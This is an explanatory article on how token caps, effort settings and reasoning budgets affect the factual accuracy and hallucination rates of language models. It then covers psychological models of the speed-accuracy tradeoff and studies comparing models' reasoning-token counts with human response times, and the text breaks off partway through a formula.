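# Output length limits and the factual reliability of language model answers

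## Length limits and measures of factual reliability

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to answer factual questions for a very large number of people, and some of the answers are false. The people who run and use these systems limit how much text the models write, because developers pay for all the text produced, users wait for it, and many readers want a short answer. Researchers study whether a model under such a limit gives fewer correct answers, gives more false ones, or says more often that it does not know. The findings depend a good deal on which text the limit shortens and on how the evaluator counts errors.

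### How a model produces an answer

Language models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the software stops it. Because the answer is produced one token at a time, a length limit doesn't trim a finished text. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a wrong name in the first line of an answer affects everything after it.

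Language models learn to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces many false statements to that origin. Spelling follows regular patterns, which a large model learns almost perfectly. But no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and a model that never learned the date can still produce a plausible one. Plausible but false statements are usually called "hallucinations."

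Most leading models now produce a reasoning trace, in which they work through the question, before the visible answer. The hosting company Together AI returns the two in separate fields. Other companies show less. OpenAI, for example, hides the raw trace but bills for it, and says its length ranges from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In a sample usage record in Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning. The reader of that answer would see about 36 tokens and could not tell from them how long the trace was. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record the two counts separately where they can.

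### Ways to limit length

The bluntest control is a token cap, which stops generation at a set maximum, even mid-sentence. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the cap covers both the reasoning trace and the visible answer. Since the trace comes first, it can use all the available tokens. OpenAI warns that users may be charged for a request that ends before any visible text appears, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

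The cap does not make the model write more concisely, because the number is not in the text that the model reads. In the forum thread *Max_tokens seems to do nothing for me 3.5 Turbo*, one developer explains to another that GPT-3.5 does not receive the setting and that a desired length has to be stated in the prompt. Developers can tell afterwards whether a response reached the cap, since Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists one label for a response that the model ended itself and another for a response that ran into the cap.

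The model receives a brevity instruction as part of the prompt, but nothing enforces it. OpenAI suggests wordings such as "Write a 50-word summary" and also offers a verbosity setting, which influences the level of detail without fixing a limit. Such requests are usually meant to shorten the visible answer. But a model without a separate reasoning trace does any working-out in that answer, so a request for one sentence removes the working along with the padding.

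A reasoning budget applies to a model's reasoning trace. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, compared models that offer it in different forms. Some accept an effort level such as low, medium or high, while others accept a number of thinking tokens as a guide. For open models that had neither control, the researchers used budget forcing, appending the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to end its trace so that it kept reasoning. Budget forcing can also shorten a trace. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), the experimenters let a model reason normally up to a chosen point, then inserted the marker that closes the trace without warning, which forced the model to move on to its answer. They used this method because the model did not reliably keep to a token budget stated in the prompt.

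Effort levels are a softer control. Anthropic's models receive the chosen level as part of the prompt, but Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The page's general description says that effort affects every output token, including visible text. However, its guidance for Claude Fable 5.2 says that effort barely changes the length of replies and advises developers who want shorter ones to ask for them in the prompt. Varying effort on such a model therefore mostly tests the effects of changing the reasoning trace and provides little evidence about short answers.

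Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory allowance for long jobs in which a model uses tools over many steps. The model sees a running countdown and can finish its work as the allowance runs down, whereas the ordinary cap cuts off its output.

Developers can also train a model to be brief, so that it produces short output without being given a limit. A model trained this way can score much higher than one with a hard cap. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a small Qwen model that averaged 62.4% on a set of benchmarks, including contest mathematics, with room for about 8,000 tokens. A hard cap of 2,048 tokens lowered the average to 31.9%, and 93% of the responses hit the cap. Versions trained to reason in roughly 2,000 tokens finished their responses and stayed within 1.4 points of the original score, although their average output was about as long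 as the capped model's.

### Right, wrong and withheld answers

Most of the measures begin with closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, each with a single short answer. A language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect, because it contradicts the right answer, even though it is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, which is more commonly called an abstention.

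Real responses do not always fit these grades. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, add a grade for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. Token caps can also cut off a response before it reaches an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats this as a separate outcome and records correctness only for responses completed before the cap. Many evaluations instead count truncated responses as failures, which can badly understate a model's ability. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raising a cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the results on 197 of 512 items and worsened none.

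The share of abstentions also depends on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure. They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which abstained on more than 80% of questions when given it.

### One example, several error rates

Suppose a model is asked the same 100 closed-book questions at low effort and then at high effort. At low effort it gets 25 right and 15 wrong and withholds 60 answers. At high effort it gets 27 right and 43 wrong and withholds 30. The table applies the commonly used measures to these invented figures.

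| Measure | Calculation | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all | 25% | 27% |
| Abstention rate | withheld ÷ all | 60% | 30% |
| Hallucination ratio | wrong ÷ all | 15% | 43% |
| Error rate among attempts | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 37.5% | 61% |
| Correct given attempted | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 62.5% | 39% |
| Wrong share of non-correct questions | wrong ÷ (wrong + withheld) | 20% | 59% |
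| F-score | harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted | 36% | 32% |
| Net score | (right − wrong) per 100 questions | +10 | −16 |

At high effort, the model withholds 30 fewer answers, and the net result is 2 more right answers and 28 more wrong ones. Accuracy barely changes, and if it is the only measure reported, high effort looks slightly better. The pattern is realistic. On SimpleQA, Zhao and colleagues found that the hallucination ratio of the open model gpt-oss-20b rose by about 25 points between low and high effort, and nearly all the new errors came on questions it had previously declined.

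The three error rates in the table measure different things. The hallucination ratio is the chance that the model answers a question falsely. The error rate among attempts is the chance that an answer the model has given is wrong, which matters to someone deciding whether to believe that answer. The wrong share of non-correct questions is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back when it fails to give the right one. The F-score and the net score each combine right and wrong answers into a single number, but they differ in how far they reward guessing.

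All three error rates are called the "hallucination rate" in published work. OpenAI uses the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use it for wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not refuse. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health care assistants, uses a similar definition. The invented model's hallucination rate at low effort could therefore be accurately reported as 15%, 37.5% or 20%, depending on the definition.

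The gaps are as wide with real models. Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 48% of the questions it answered and GPT-4o on 45%. But Llama refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so Llama gave a wrong answer to about 8% of all questions and GPT-4o to about 43%.

The Artificial Analysis hallucination rate needs particular care with strong models, because its denominator, the questions a model did not answer correctly, shrinks as accuracy rises. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the firm's benchmark with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. Multiplying the firm's rate by one minus the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. On the benchmark's first edition, Jackson and colleagues reported a much lower rate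 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. The two editions use different questions, so these figures do not rank the models, but they show that the rate alone is a poor guide to how many false answers a user should expect.

A model can also achieve a low error rate by declining to answer. *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have scored 0 on their net measure and placed fourth of the 36 models they first tested. An error rate therefore means little without the accuracy or abstention rate. If every response is right, wrong or withheld, any two of those shares are enough to calculate everything in the table. OpenAI's post gives all three for two of its models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini had 22%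 right, 26% wrong and 52% withheld, while the older o4-mini had 24%, 75% and 1%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The effort level behind a figure also matters. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." An evaluator who applied that rule to each measure in the invented example would report 27% accuracy and a 15% hallucination ratio, a combination the model achieved at neither setting.

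Grading mistakes matter little compared with these choices. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two, whereas the choice of denominator can move the result by tens of points.

### Longer answers, confidence and faithfulness

An answer of several paragraphs may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single grade is inadequate. Factual precision is the share of an answer's separate factual claims that evidence supports. Counting errors by response instead of by claim can change the result. An OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows both measures on one axis labelled "Hallucination Rate". For the model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. A longer response has more claims that could be wrong, so length alone can raise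 the second figure while the first stays the same.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 75% confidence for each of many answers, about three quarters of them are correct. An evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence, or infer it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer appears. Wei and colleagues used both methods, repeating the question 100 times for the second.

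Faithfulness has two senses. Source faithfulness means that an answer, such as a summary, says only what its source document supports, even if the document is mistaken. Reasoning faithfulness means that the steps written in a model's reasoning trace reflect what actually led it to its answer. These steps can be misleading even when the answer is correct.

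## How psychologists model the trade between speed and accuracy

People also give fewer correct answers when they have less time, an effect psychologists have studied for more than a century. Their models separate the quality of a person's information from when the person stops. A raw score combines the two, so someone who gets 70% of a test right may know little, or may know a good deal and have answered too soon. A language model's score under a length limit is ambiguous in the same way.

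### Experiments with limited time

Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first study of this tradeoff in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted the responses by how long each had taken. Accuracy varied with response time in an orderly way. But people in an experiment like this answer when they feel ready, and the experimenter can't tell how sure each person wanted to be before answering.

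Later researchers therefore tried to control the pace. Telling people to hurry or to be careful has large effects, though people interpret the words differently and tend to return to their usual speed. In the 1960s Fitts used points instead. A fast correct answer always earned one point and a slow wrong answer always lost one. When Fitts wanted speed, he deducted half a point for a slow correct answer and only a tenth of a point for a fast wrong one. When he wanted accuracy, he swapped those two penalties.

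A deadline is simpler. The experimenter announces a time limit, say 300 milliseconds, for a whole block of trials, and a tone or message follows any late response. People know the limit in advance, so they can settle for weaker evidence from the start, and they can still answer early.

The response-signal method, which Reed introduced in 1973, takes away that freedom. A cue arrives at an unpredictable moment, and the person must answer at once. Because nobody can prepare for the moment, the experimenter interrupts much the same mental process at different points. The method is weaker at long delays, because a person may have already decided and be waiting for the cue. Dambacher and Hübner gave the same people the same task with deadlines and with signals. According to Heitz, the two speed-accuracy curves agreed surprisingly well, although accuracy was somewhat lower with signals, perhaps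 because watching for the cue takes effort.

Ollman proposed in the 1960s that people under time pressure either guess at once or complete the whole decision, and that the pressure changes only how often they do each. Such a mix can produce a smooth curve of average accuracy against time. If guesses take 0.25 seconds and are right half the time, while full decisions take 0.65 seconds and are always right, an even mix averages 75% accuracy at 0.45 seconds, although neither kind of response is 75% accurate. Yellott found this pattern in an easy color task. Swensson used a harder task and set aside the likely guesses, and accuracy still rose with time in the remaining responses. Reed found the same result using signals that prevented fast guesses. People do guess when the time limit is tight enough, but they can also answer from partial information.

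### The memory-retrieval curve

Wayne Wickelgren, Barbara Dosher and Brian McElree used interruptions of this kind to trace how quickly people retrieve something from memory. McElree and Dosher (1989), in *Serial Position and Set Size in Short-Term Memory*, showed people lists of three to six words, followed by a test word that they had to recognize as old or new. In such experiments, as Franck and Wagers (2020), in *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, describe them, the signals come between about 100 and 3,000 milliseconds after the test word. Accuracy starts at chance, climbs, and then levels off. The usual equation for the curve is:

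d′(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − t0))), for t later than t0

The measure d′ ("d-prime") compares how often people call a word old when it was on the list with how often they do so when it wasn't. It is zero for someone who can't tell the difference. A person who favors neither response is right 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and 93% of the time at a d′ of 3.

The other letters stand for quantities that an experimenter can estimate. The starting time, t0, is when useful information first becomes available, and every answer before it is a guess. The ceiling, L, is the accuracy a person reaches with unlimited time. The rate, b, sets how fast accuracy approaches the ceiling. Accuracy rises 63% of the way to the ceiling in the first interval of 1/b after t0, and 63% of the remaining distance in each further interval of that length.

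Suppose a well-known fact has a ceiling of 3, a barely known one has a ceiling of 1, and both have a starting time of 0.4 seconds and a rate of 2 per second. These invented values give the following results, where the percentages assume a person has no bias between the two responses.

| Time allowed | Well-known fact (L = 3) | Barely known fact (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | d′ 0, 50% right | d′ 0, 50% right |
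| 0.9 seconds | d′ 1.90, 83% right | d′ 0.63, 62% right |
| 1.4 seconds | d′ 2.59, 90% right | d′ 0.86, 67% right |
| 2.4 seconds | d′ 2.95, 93% right | d′ 0.98, 69% right |
| No limit | d′ 3, 93% right | d′ 1, 69% right |

For the barely known fact, waiting 2.4 seconds instead of 1.4 raises accuracy by about two percentage points, and the person is still wrong nearly a third of the time. Waiting longer doesn't help, because d′ for this fact never rises above 1. The well-known fact passes a d′ of 1 about 0.2 seconds after retrieval begins.

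The experiments show that ceiling and rate can change separately. In the word-list studies that Franck and Wagers review, the ceiling rises steadily for more recent words, while the retrieval rate is the same for every word except the last, which people retrieve faster. McElree found something similar with sentences. To judge whether "It was the scandal that the celebrity relished" makes sense, a reader must connect the final verb with "scandal." Putting another clause between the two lowered the ceiling but didn't change the rate.

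Heitz and Engle had people identify a letter surrounded by distracting ones, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working-memory capacity started at the same accuracy and reached the same maximum, but the high-capacity group reached it sooner. Testing only at a deadline in the middle of that range would have made the low-capacity group look less able, while testing only at a long deadline would have hidden the difference.

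Some questions need more than one act of retrieval. In *Serial Retrieval Processes in the Recovery of Order Information*, people judged which of two words had appeared more recently in a list. Both the response times and the interruption curves suggested that they searched back through the list from its recent end, whereas people seem to reach a single word directly. The time a search takes depends on where the item is in the list, and an early interruption can stop the person before they reach it.

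### The drift diffusion model

The retrieval curve describes accuracy at a moment the experimenter picks, but it doesn't explain why people stop when they do if the timing is up to them. The most widely used account is the drift diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. It builds on a wartime statistical method for inspecting goods, in which an inspector samples items one at a time and stops once the evidence for accepting or rejecting the batch is strong enough.

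The model covers a choice between two answers. A running total of evidence starts at zero. Positive values favor the right answer and negative values favor the wrong one. In each short interval Δt, the total changes by vΔt plus a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s√Δt. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds toward the right answer, and s measures the noise. The person responds when the total reaches a decision boundary, at +a for the right answer or −a for the wrong one. Ratcliff's model also includes the time needed to take in the question and press the button, but the formulas below leave this out.

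Two equations follow:

Accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The first follows from the normal distribution: at any elapsed time, a total with this drift and noise is exp(2av/s²) times as likely to be at +a as at −a, and that factor is the odds of being right. The second follows because the average total at the moment of stopping must equal the drift rate multiplied by the average time taken.

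With a drift rate of 0.5, noise of 1 and boundaries at +1 and −1, the model gives 73% accuracy. Since 73% of decisions end at +1 and 27% at −1, the average endpoint is 0.46, which takes 0.92 units of time to reach at a drift of 0.5 per unit. Moving the boundaries out to ±2 raises accuracy to 88% and mean time to 3.05, and moving them to ±3 raises accuracy to 95% and mean time to 5.43. The second move adds slightly more time than the first but only 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 15.

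Each unit added to the boundary multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Once the boundary is fairly high, the mean time grows almost in proportion to it, so the logarithm of the odds should rise in roughly a straight line with time. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found such a line across a wide variety of tasks.

If the drift rate is zero, as for a person with no information, accuracy is 50% at every boundary. The mean time becomes a²/s², so moving the boundary from 1 to 2 makes the person take four times as long, on average, to guess. Caution improves accuracy only if there is evidence to collect, and an observer who sees someone deliberate for a long time can't tell from that alone whether there is any.

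### Fixed deadlines and self-chosen stopping

A person in the diffusion model stops early when the evidence happens to be clear and continues when it is mixed. Suppose instead that everyone must answer at exactly time T and picks whichever side the total is on. The total then has a mean of vT and a standard deviation of s√T, so the share of right answers is:

Accuracy = Φ(v√T/s)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. The next table compares the two rules at equal average time, again with a drift rate of 0.5 and noise of 1.

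| Decision boundary | Average time | Accuracy with self-chosen stopping | Accuracy if everyone answers at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 73% | 68% |
| 2 | 3.05 | 88% | 81% |
| 3 | 5.43 | 95% | 88% |

Self-chosen stopping reaches 88% accuracy in 3.05 units of time on average, while a fixed deadline needs about 5.6 units to reach the same accuracy. The deadline wastes time on trials that were already clear and cuts off those that needed longer. An imposed limit is therefore less accurate than self-chosen stopping with the same average time, even though the quality of the evidence is identical.

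The deadline formula also differs from the retrieval curve in having no ceiling. With any positive drift rate, √T keeps growing and accuracy approaches 100%. Ratcliff's full model does produce a ceiling, because the drift rate varies from trial to trial. If it varies normally around v with standard deviation η, accuracy at a late deadline levels off at Φ(v/η), which is 84% when both equal 0.5. On the other 16% of trials the drift is negative, meaning that the person's evidence points to the wrong answer, as when someone has mixed up two capital cities. More time then only brings them closer to that answer.

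### Choosing when to stop

If there is no penalty for taking longer, the best boundary is as high as possible. In 2006, Bogacz and colleagues worked out the best boundary for a person who makes many decisions in a row and wants as many correct answers per minute as possible. Their reward rate is the proportion of correct answers divided by the average length of a trial, including the pause before the next one. This rate falls if the boundary is so low that the person makes many errors, or so high that they complete too few trials.

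The best boundary depends on the length of the pause. In the example with a drift rate of 0.5, a boundary of 1 is best when the fixed part of each trial lasts about 5.4 units, and a boundary of 2 is best when it lasts about 16.8. Longer pauses leave fewer trials in a given time, so each one deserves more care. With a drift rate of zero, the best policy is to guess immediately, since waiting can't improve the answer.

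Heitz reports that people come fairly close to this in simple perceptual tasks and adjust when the pause changes, though adjusting can take about 20 trials and some people never do. They do less well in slower tasks. Duggins and Eliasmith (2024), in *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, modeled 55 people who watched price movements for two stocks, one every half second, and chose the better stock whenever they liked. They had limited time and were rewarded for the total number of correct choices. Most people sampled for too long and so made too few choices, which suggests that they valued accuracy more than the payoff justified.

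Experiments often find that fast answers are more accurate than slow ones, although the trade between speed and accuracy might suggest the opposite. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) explains this finding by starting from the point that when people choose when to stop, the time they take is a sign of how the decision is going.

Slow answers contain more errors partly because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with a drift rate of 1.5, and half are hard, with a drift rate of 0.5, and that the boundary is 1 for both. The person gets 95% of the easy ones right, taking 0.60 units of time on average, and 73% of the hard ones, taking 0.92. The slow answers therefore come disproportionately from the hard questions. Extra care would still help with both kinds, since a boundary of 2 raises accuracy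 to 99.8% on the easy questions and 88% on the hard ones.

The boundary may also fall while the person is deciding. In the simplest version of the model it stays constant, and *Fast and slow errors* notes that, as a result, a response's speed within one condition is unrelated to its chance of being right. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a question of fixed difficulty, accuracy falls with decision time if and only if the boundary falls. With a drift rate of 0.5, a person is right 88% of the time if they stop when the boundary is at 2, 73% if it has fallen to 1, and 62% if it has fallen to 0.5.

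Whether a shrinking boundary makes sense depends on what the person believes beforehand. Someone who knows that one option is better by a fixed amount should keep the boundary constant, because a total near zero after a long wait is just noise. In most real choices the size of the difference is unknown too. A total near zero then suggests that the options are about equally good, and that little is lost by picking either. Further evidence also changes the person's estimate less and less. For late times, Fudenberg and colleagues show that the best boundary is close to:

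b(t) = 1/(2c(1/σ² + t/α²))

Here c is the penalty for each unit of time, σ² is how much the person expects the value of an option to vary, and α is the noise in the evidence. Doubling c halves the boundary. A larger σ² raises it, which fits the fact that people spend longer comparing houses than lunches. The exact boundary does not necessarily fall at every moment, but a person with correct expectations who faces many such choices will, on average, be less accurate on the ones that take longer. In data on choices between consumer items, this approximate boundary described more participants than a constant one did.

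So a finding that slow answers contain more errors doesn't show that thinking longer causes errors. Fudenberg and colleagues state that an agent forced to decide later has more information. When different people are compared, the slower ones can even be more accurate, because people who are more reluctant to spend time stop early on every question and make more mistakes. To measure how time affects accuracy, an experimenter has to set the response time, as the response-signal studies do.

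### Evidence against the standard model

Psychologists who use the diffusion model usually assume that time pressure changes only the decision boundary and that difficulty changes only the drift rate, an assumption called selective influence. It lets researchers say that hurried people are less cautious but no less able to process the evidence.

Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, tested the assumption with an unusually large amount of data. Twenty people each completed 5,000 trials, in which they saw a striped patch at one of five contrasts for 33 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted left or right. A correct answer earned one point, worth one cent, and each second of response time cost 4, 2, 1, 0.5 or 0 points, depending on the block. Five people couldn't respond quickly enough under the heaviest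 penalty, so the main analysis excludes them, though the results were similar when they were included. Under that penalty, the other 15 took 277 milliseconds on average and were barely more accurate than chance.

Three features of the response times followed a U-shaped curve as the pressure eased: the gap between errors and correct responses, the spread relative to the mean, and the skewness, which measures how far the distribution stretches toward slow responses. Errors were 13 milliseconds faster than correct responses under the heaviest penalty, 38 milliseconds faster under the next, and 51 milliseconds slower with no penalty. A model with a separate boundary for each penalty and a separate drift rate for each contrast reproduced none of the three curves.

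The model's failure to explain the gap in response time between errors and correct responses is awkward, because Ratcliff and others had already extended the model to deal with it. In the extended model, a drift rate that varies between trials makes errors slow, and a variable starting point makes them fast. In Rafiei and Rahnev's simulations, changing the boundary could then enlarge or shrink the gap but not reverse it, as long as the variation in starting point stayed proportional to the boundary. If the variation was fixed instead, a U-shaped curve could appear, but some decisions in the fastest blocks would have to start beyond the boundary, before any evidence had arrived.

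The researchers also fitted the model to each condition separately and let all the main quantities vary. Time pressure affected the drift rate slightly more than the boundary, with standardized effects of 2.89 and 2.45, where 0.8 counts as large. Taken literally, this means hurried people collected worse evidence as well as less of it. *The samplr package*, a guide to software for modeling cognition, gives the more usual ranking, based on work by Ratcliff and McKoon, in which the boundary contributes most and the drift rate less.

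The case against the model depends largely on the fastest blocks, which give two of the three curves their shape. Without those blocks, the model could account for skewness but still not for the other two features. The researchers had also told participants that the best strategy in those blocks was to respond as fast as possible regardless of accuracy, which encourages guessing. Ratcliff and Kang replied later in 2021 that a mixture of diffusion and fast guesses can explain the results. They keep the diffusion process but give up the idea that a single process produces every response. It is safer to conclude that a changed boundary explains much of the effect of moderate pressure, and that extreme pressure can make people switch strategies.

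Recordings from the brain raise a related doubt. Heitz and Schall trained monkeys to search a display either quickly or accurately. Before each choice, the activity of single neurons rose to a threshold, much as the model suggests. But the threshold was higher when the monkeys hurried, and the model requires it to be lower. The neurons also responded more strongly to what the monkeys saw when they hurried. Time pressure seems to change several stages of a decision together.

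The model also has trouble with slower, more deliberate choices. Duggins and Eliasmith found that a standard diffusion model could fit the distribution of response times but often mispredicted accuracy, and that it did poorly on the stock task. The model's basic form also covers only two possible answers, with no boundary for "I don't know." Researchers have extended it to confidence judgments, but they understand less well how it should work when a person must pick one name out of thousands.

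## Whether tokens behave like human thinking time

The formulas for human decisions would help to predict the effect of a length limit if tokens played the part of time. The simplest way to match the quantities is this:

| In the models of human decisions | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Time spent deciding | Reasoning tokens produced before the answer |
| Drift rate | Information gained per token |
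| Decision boundary | Whatever makes the model stop reasoning and answer |
| Ceiling of the retrieval curve | What the model learned in training |

Under this mapping, a smaller reasoning budget lowers only the boundary. Accuracy should then fall smoothly as the budget shrinks, and no budget should raise it above the ceiling. Even without a limit, the questions that take people longest should also take models the most tokens, if the same questions are hard for both.

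### Human response times and reasoning tokens

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction by giving people and reasoning models the same problems. The MIT researchers timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends mostly on its hardware, as Michalowski explains in *The cost of thinking*. The published study covers seven tasks. The easiest was arithmetic, and the hardest was puzzles in which the solver works out how one colored grid becomes another.

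In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average within a task, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Between tasks the correlation was 0.97, but that figure compares only seven averages. It shows that people and the model both spend longer on grid puzzles than on sums, but it is little evidence about individual questions.

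Long questions could produce such a correlation by themselves, since they take longer to read and may prompt longer traces. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed the effect of question length. Each of 120 people read 40 short scenarios, from a pool of 160, and chose which of two explanations better connected the start of a story to its end. Question length correlated with response time at 0.67. After the correction, seven reasoning models still showed correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. However, DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace and was told to think step by step, reached 0.20. The gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 (0.33) could be due to chance, so much of the agreement may not depend on reasoning training.

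The relationship also appears in tasks with no strictly correct answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, asked 1,854 people which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a content policy. The study also gave nearly 30,000 of the same pairs to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each model, people took just over one second longer when the model used one standard deviation more reasoning tokens, after adjusting for differences between people and for practice. The median human decision took 11 seconds. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took 4.5 seconds longer and all three models used at least one standard deviation more tokens.

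Token counts don't track human thinking time on every task. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used made-up Italian words, such as "mavinchi", and asked which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. They compared the response times of 60 people in each of two experiments with the token counts of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Only one of eight correlations was statistically reliable, at 0.28, and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. The researchers conclude that there is no general correspondence on this kind of task. But with only 50 items per experiment, a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to count as reliable, so they could easily have missed a weak one. Judging the feel of an invented word also involves little step-by-step reasoning, which may be why token counts didn't rise with difficulty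 for humans.

### Correlation across questions and shared mechanisms

Two systems can take longer on the same problems even if they use different methods. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and a child using long multiplication both take longer on 47 × 86 than on 3 × 4, so their times would correlate because both depend on the size of the numbers. Dujmović made this objection to the MIT study by comparing a bird with a car. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a similarity in how much work problems take, not claiming that people and models use the same algorithm.

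Comparing attempts at the same question removes the differences between questions. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) made this comparison with data from the MIT study. Grid puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But among people who tried the same puzzle, those who solved it spent about 27% longer than those who failed, whereas the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. The ratio of the length of successful attempts to that of failed ones was about half as large for the models as for the people.

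Part of the human pattern comes from people who made a few changes to the grid and gave up. Adjusting for the number of changes halved the difference between success and failure. The models' failed traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" than successful traces of the same length. A second task, on intuitive reasoning, gave results in the same direction. In a third, on relations between objects, the direction for the models depended on how Wang fitted the data, and each model had made only five to eight errors. The data include only one attempt per model on each item, so the comparison is between different models and can't show what happens when a single model tries again.

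A process that accumulates evidence can produce either short or long failures. Failures are short when people give up early on hard puzzles, and long when the amount of evidence required for an answer falls during a long search. The results do suggest that models and people use different rules for when to stop, but a correlation across questions can't reveal this difference.

Difficulty may change what a model does as well as how long it does it. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, traced models' hidden states, the internal numbers computed at each token, as a path through space. Longer paths tend to look less direct, so the researchers corrected for length. Harder problems then went with straighter paths in programming, mathematics and logic, the reverse of the uncorrected result. In programming, the median correlation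 was 0.41 for models trained to reason and close to zero for comparable models without that training. A difference in drift rate alone between easy and hard problems would not obviously explain this.

### Changing the amount of reasoning

A more direct test is to vary the reasoning budget. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b and found little change in accuracy on five of six tasks. They took this as evidence that trace length reflects learned wordiness. Hu and Wang also varied the effort setting, in two gpt-oss models, and found that the correlation between token counts and human time across tasks stayed at about 0.89 at low, medium and high effort. They concluded that training fixes how a model divides its tokens among problems, while the effort setting acts as an upper limit.

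Their evidence for this is thin, because the setting barely changed the number of tokens. On arithmetic the average hardly moved, and traces whose lengths stay the same will keep the same correlation with human times. Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more informative. The harder kind, for example sums with three numbers instead of two or with carrying, took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a habit of wordiness alone wouldn't produce.

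Arthur found a clearer effect of effort by separating the questions by difficulty. Going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.5% to 86.3% overall, and from 54% to 69% on the third of the questions that people found hardest. The mapping predicts roughly this, since a higher boundary makes little difference when the answer is already nearly certain.

### People reasoning against a countdown

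In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman (2025) gave 162 people a task that needs several steps, and put half of them under a time limit. Participants saw a machine with five colored lights in a chain. The two lights in each neighboring pair were either always in the same state or always in opposite states. People practiced on neighboring pairs until they made almost no mistakes, and then had to predict any light from any other. The timed half had five seconds per question, with a visible countdown, and a late answer counted as wrong.

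The researchers expected the limit to do little harm on neighboring lights and to reduce people to guessing on the rest. Instead, accuracy dropped at every distance, including on the pairs people had practiced. This fits a person who still works along the chain but makes more mistakes at each link. If the chance of a mistake at each of n links is p, two mistakes cancel out, and the share of correct answers is:

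Accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2

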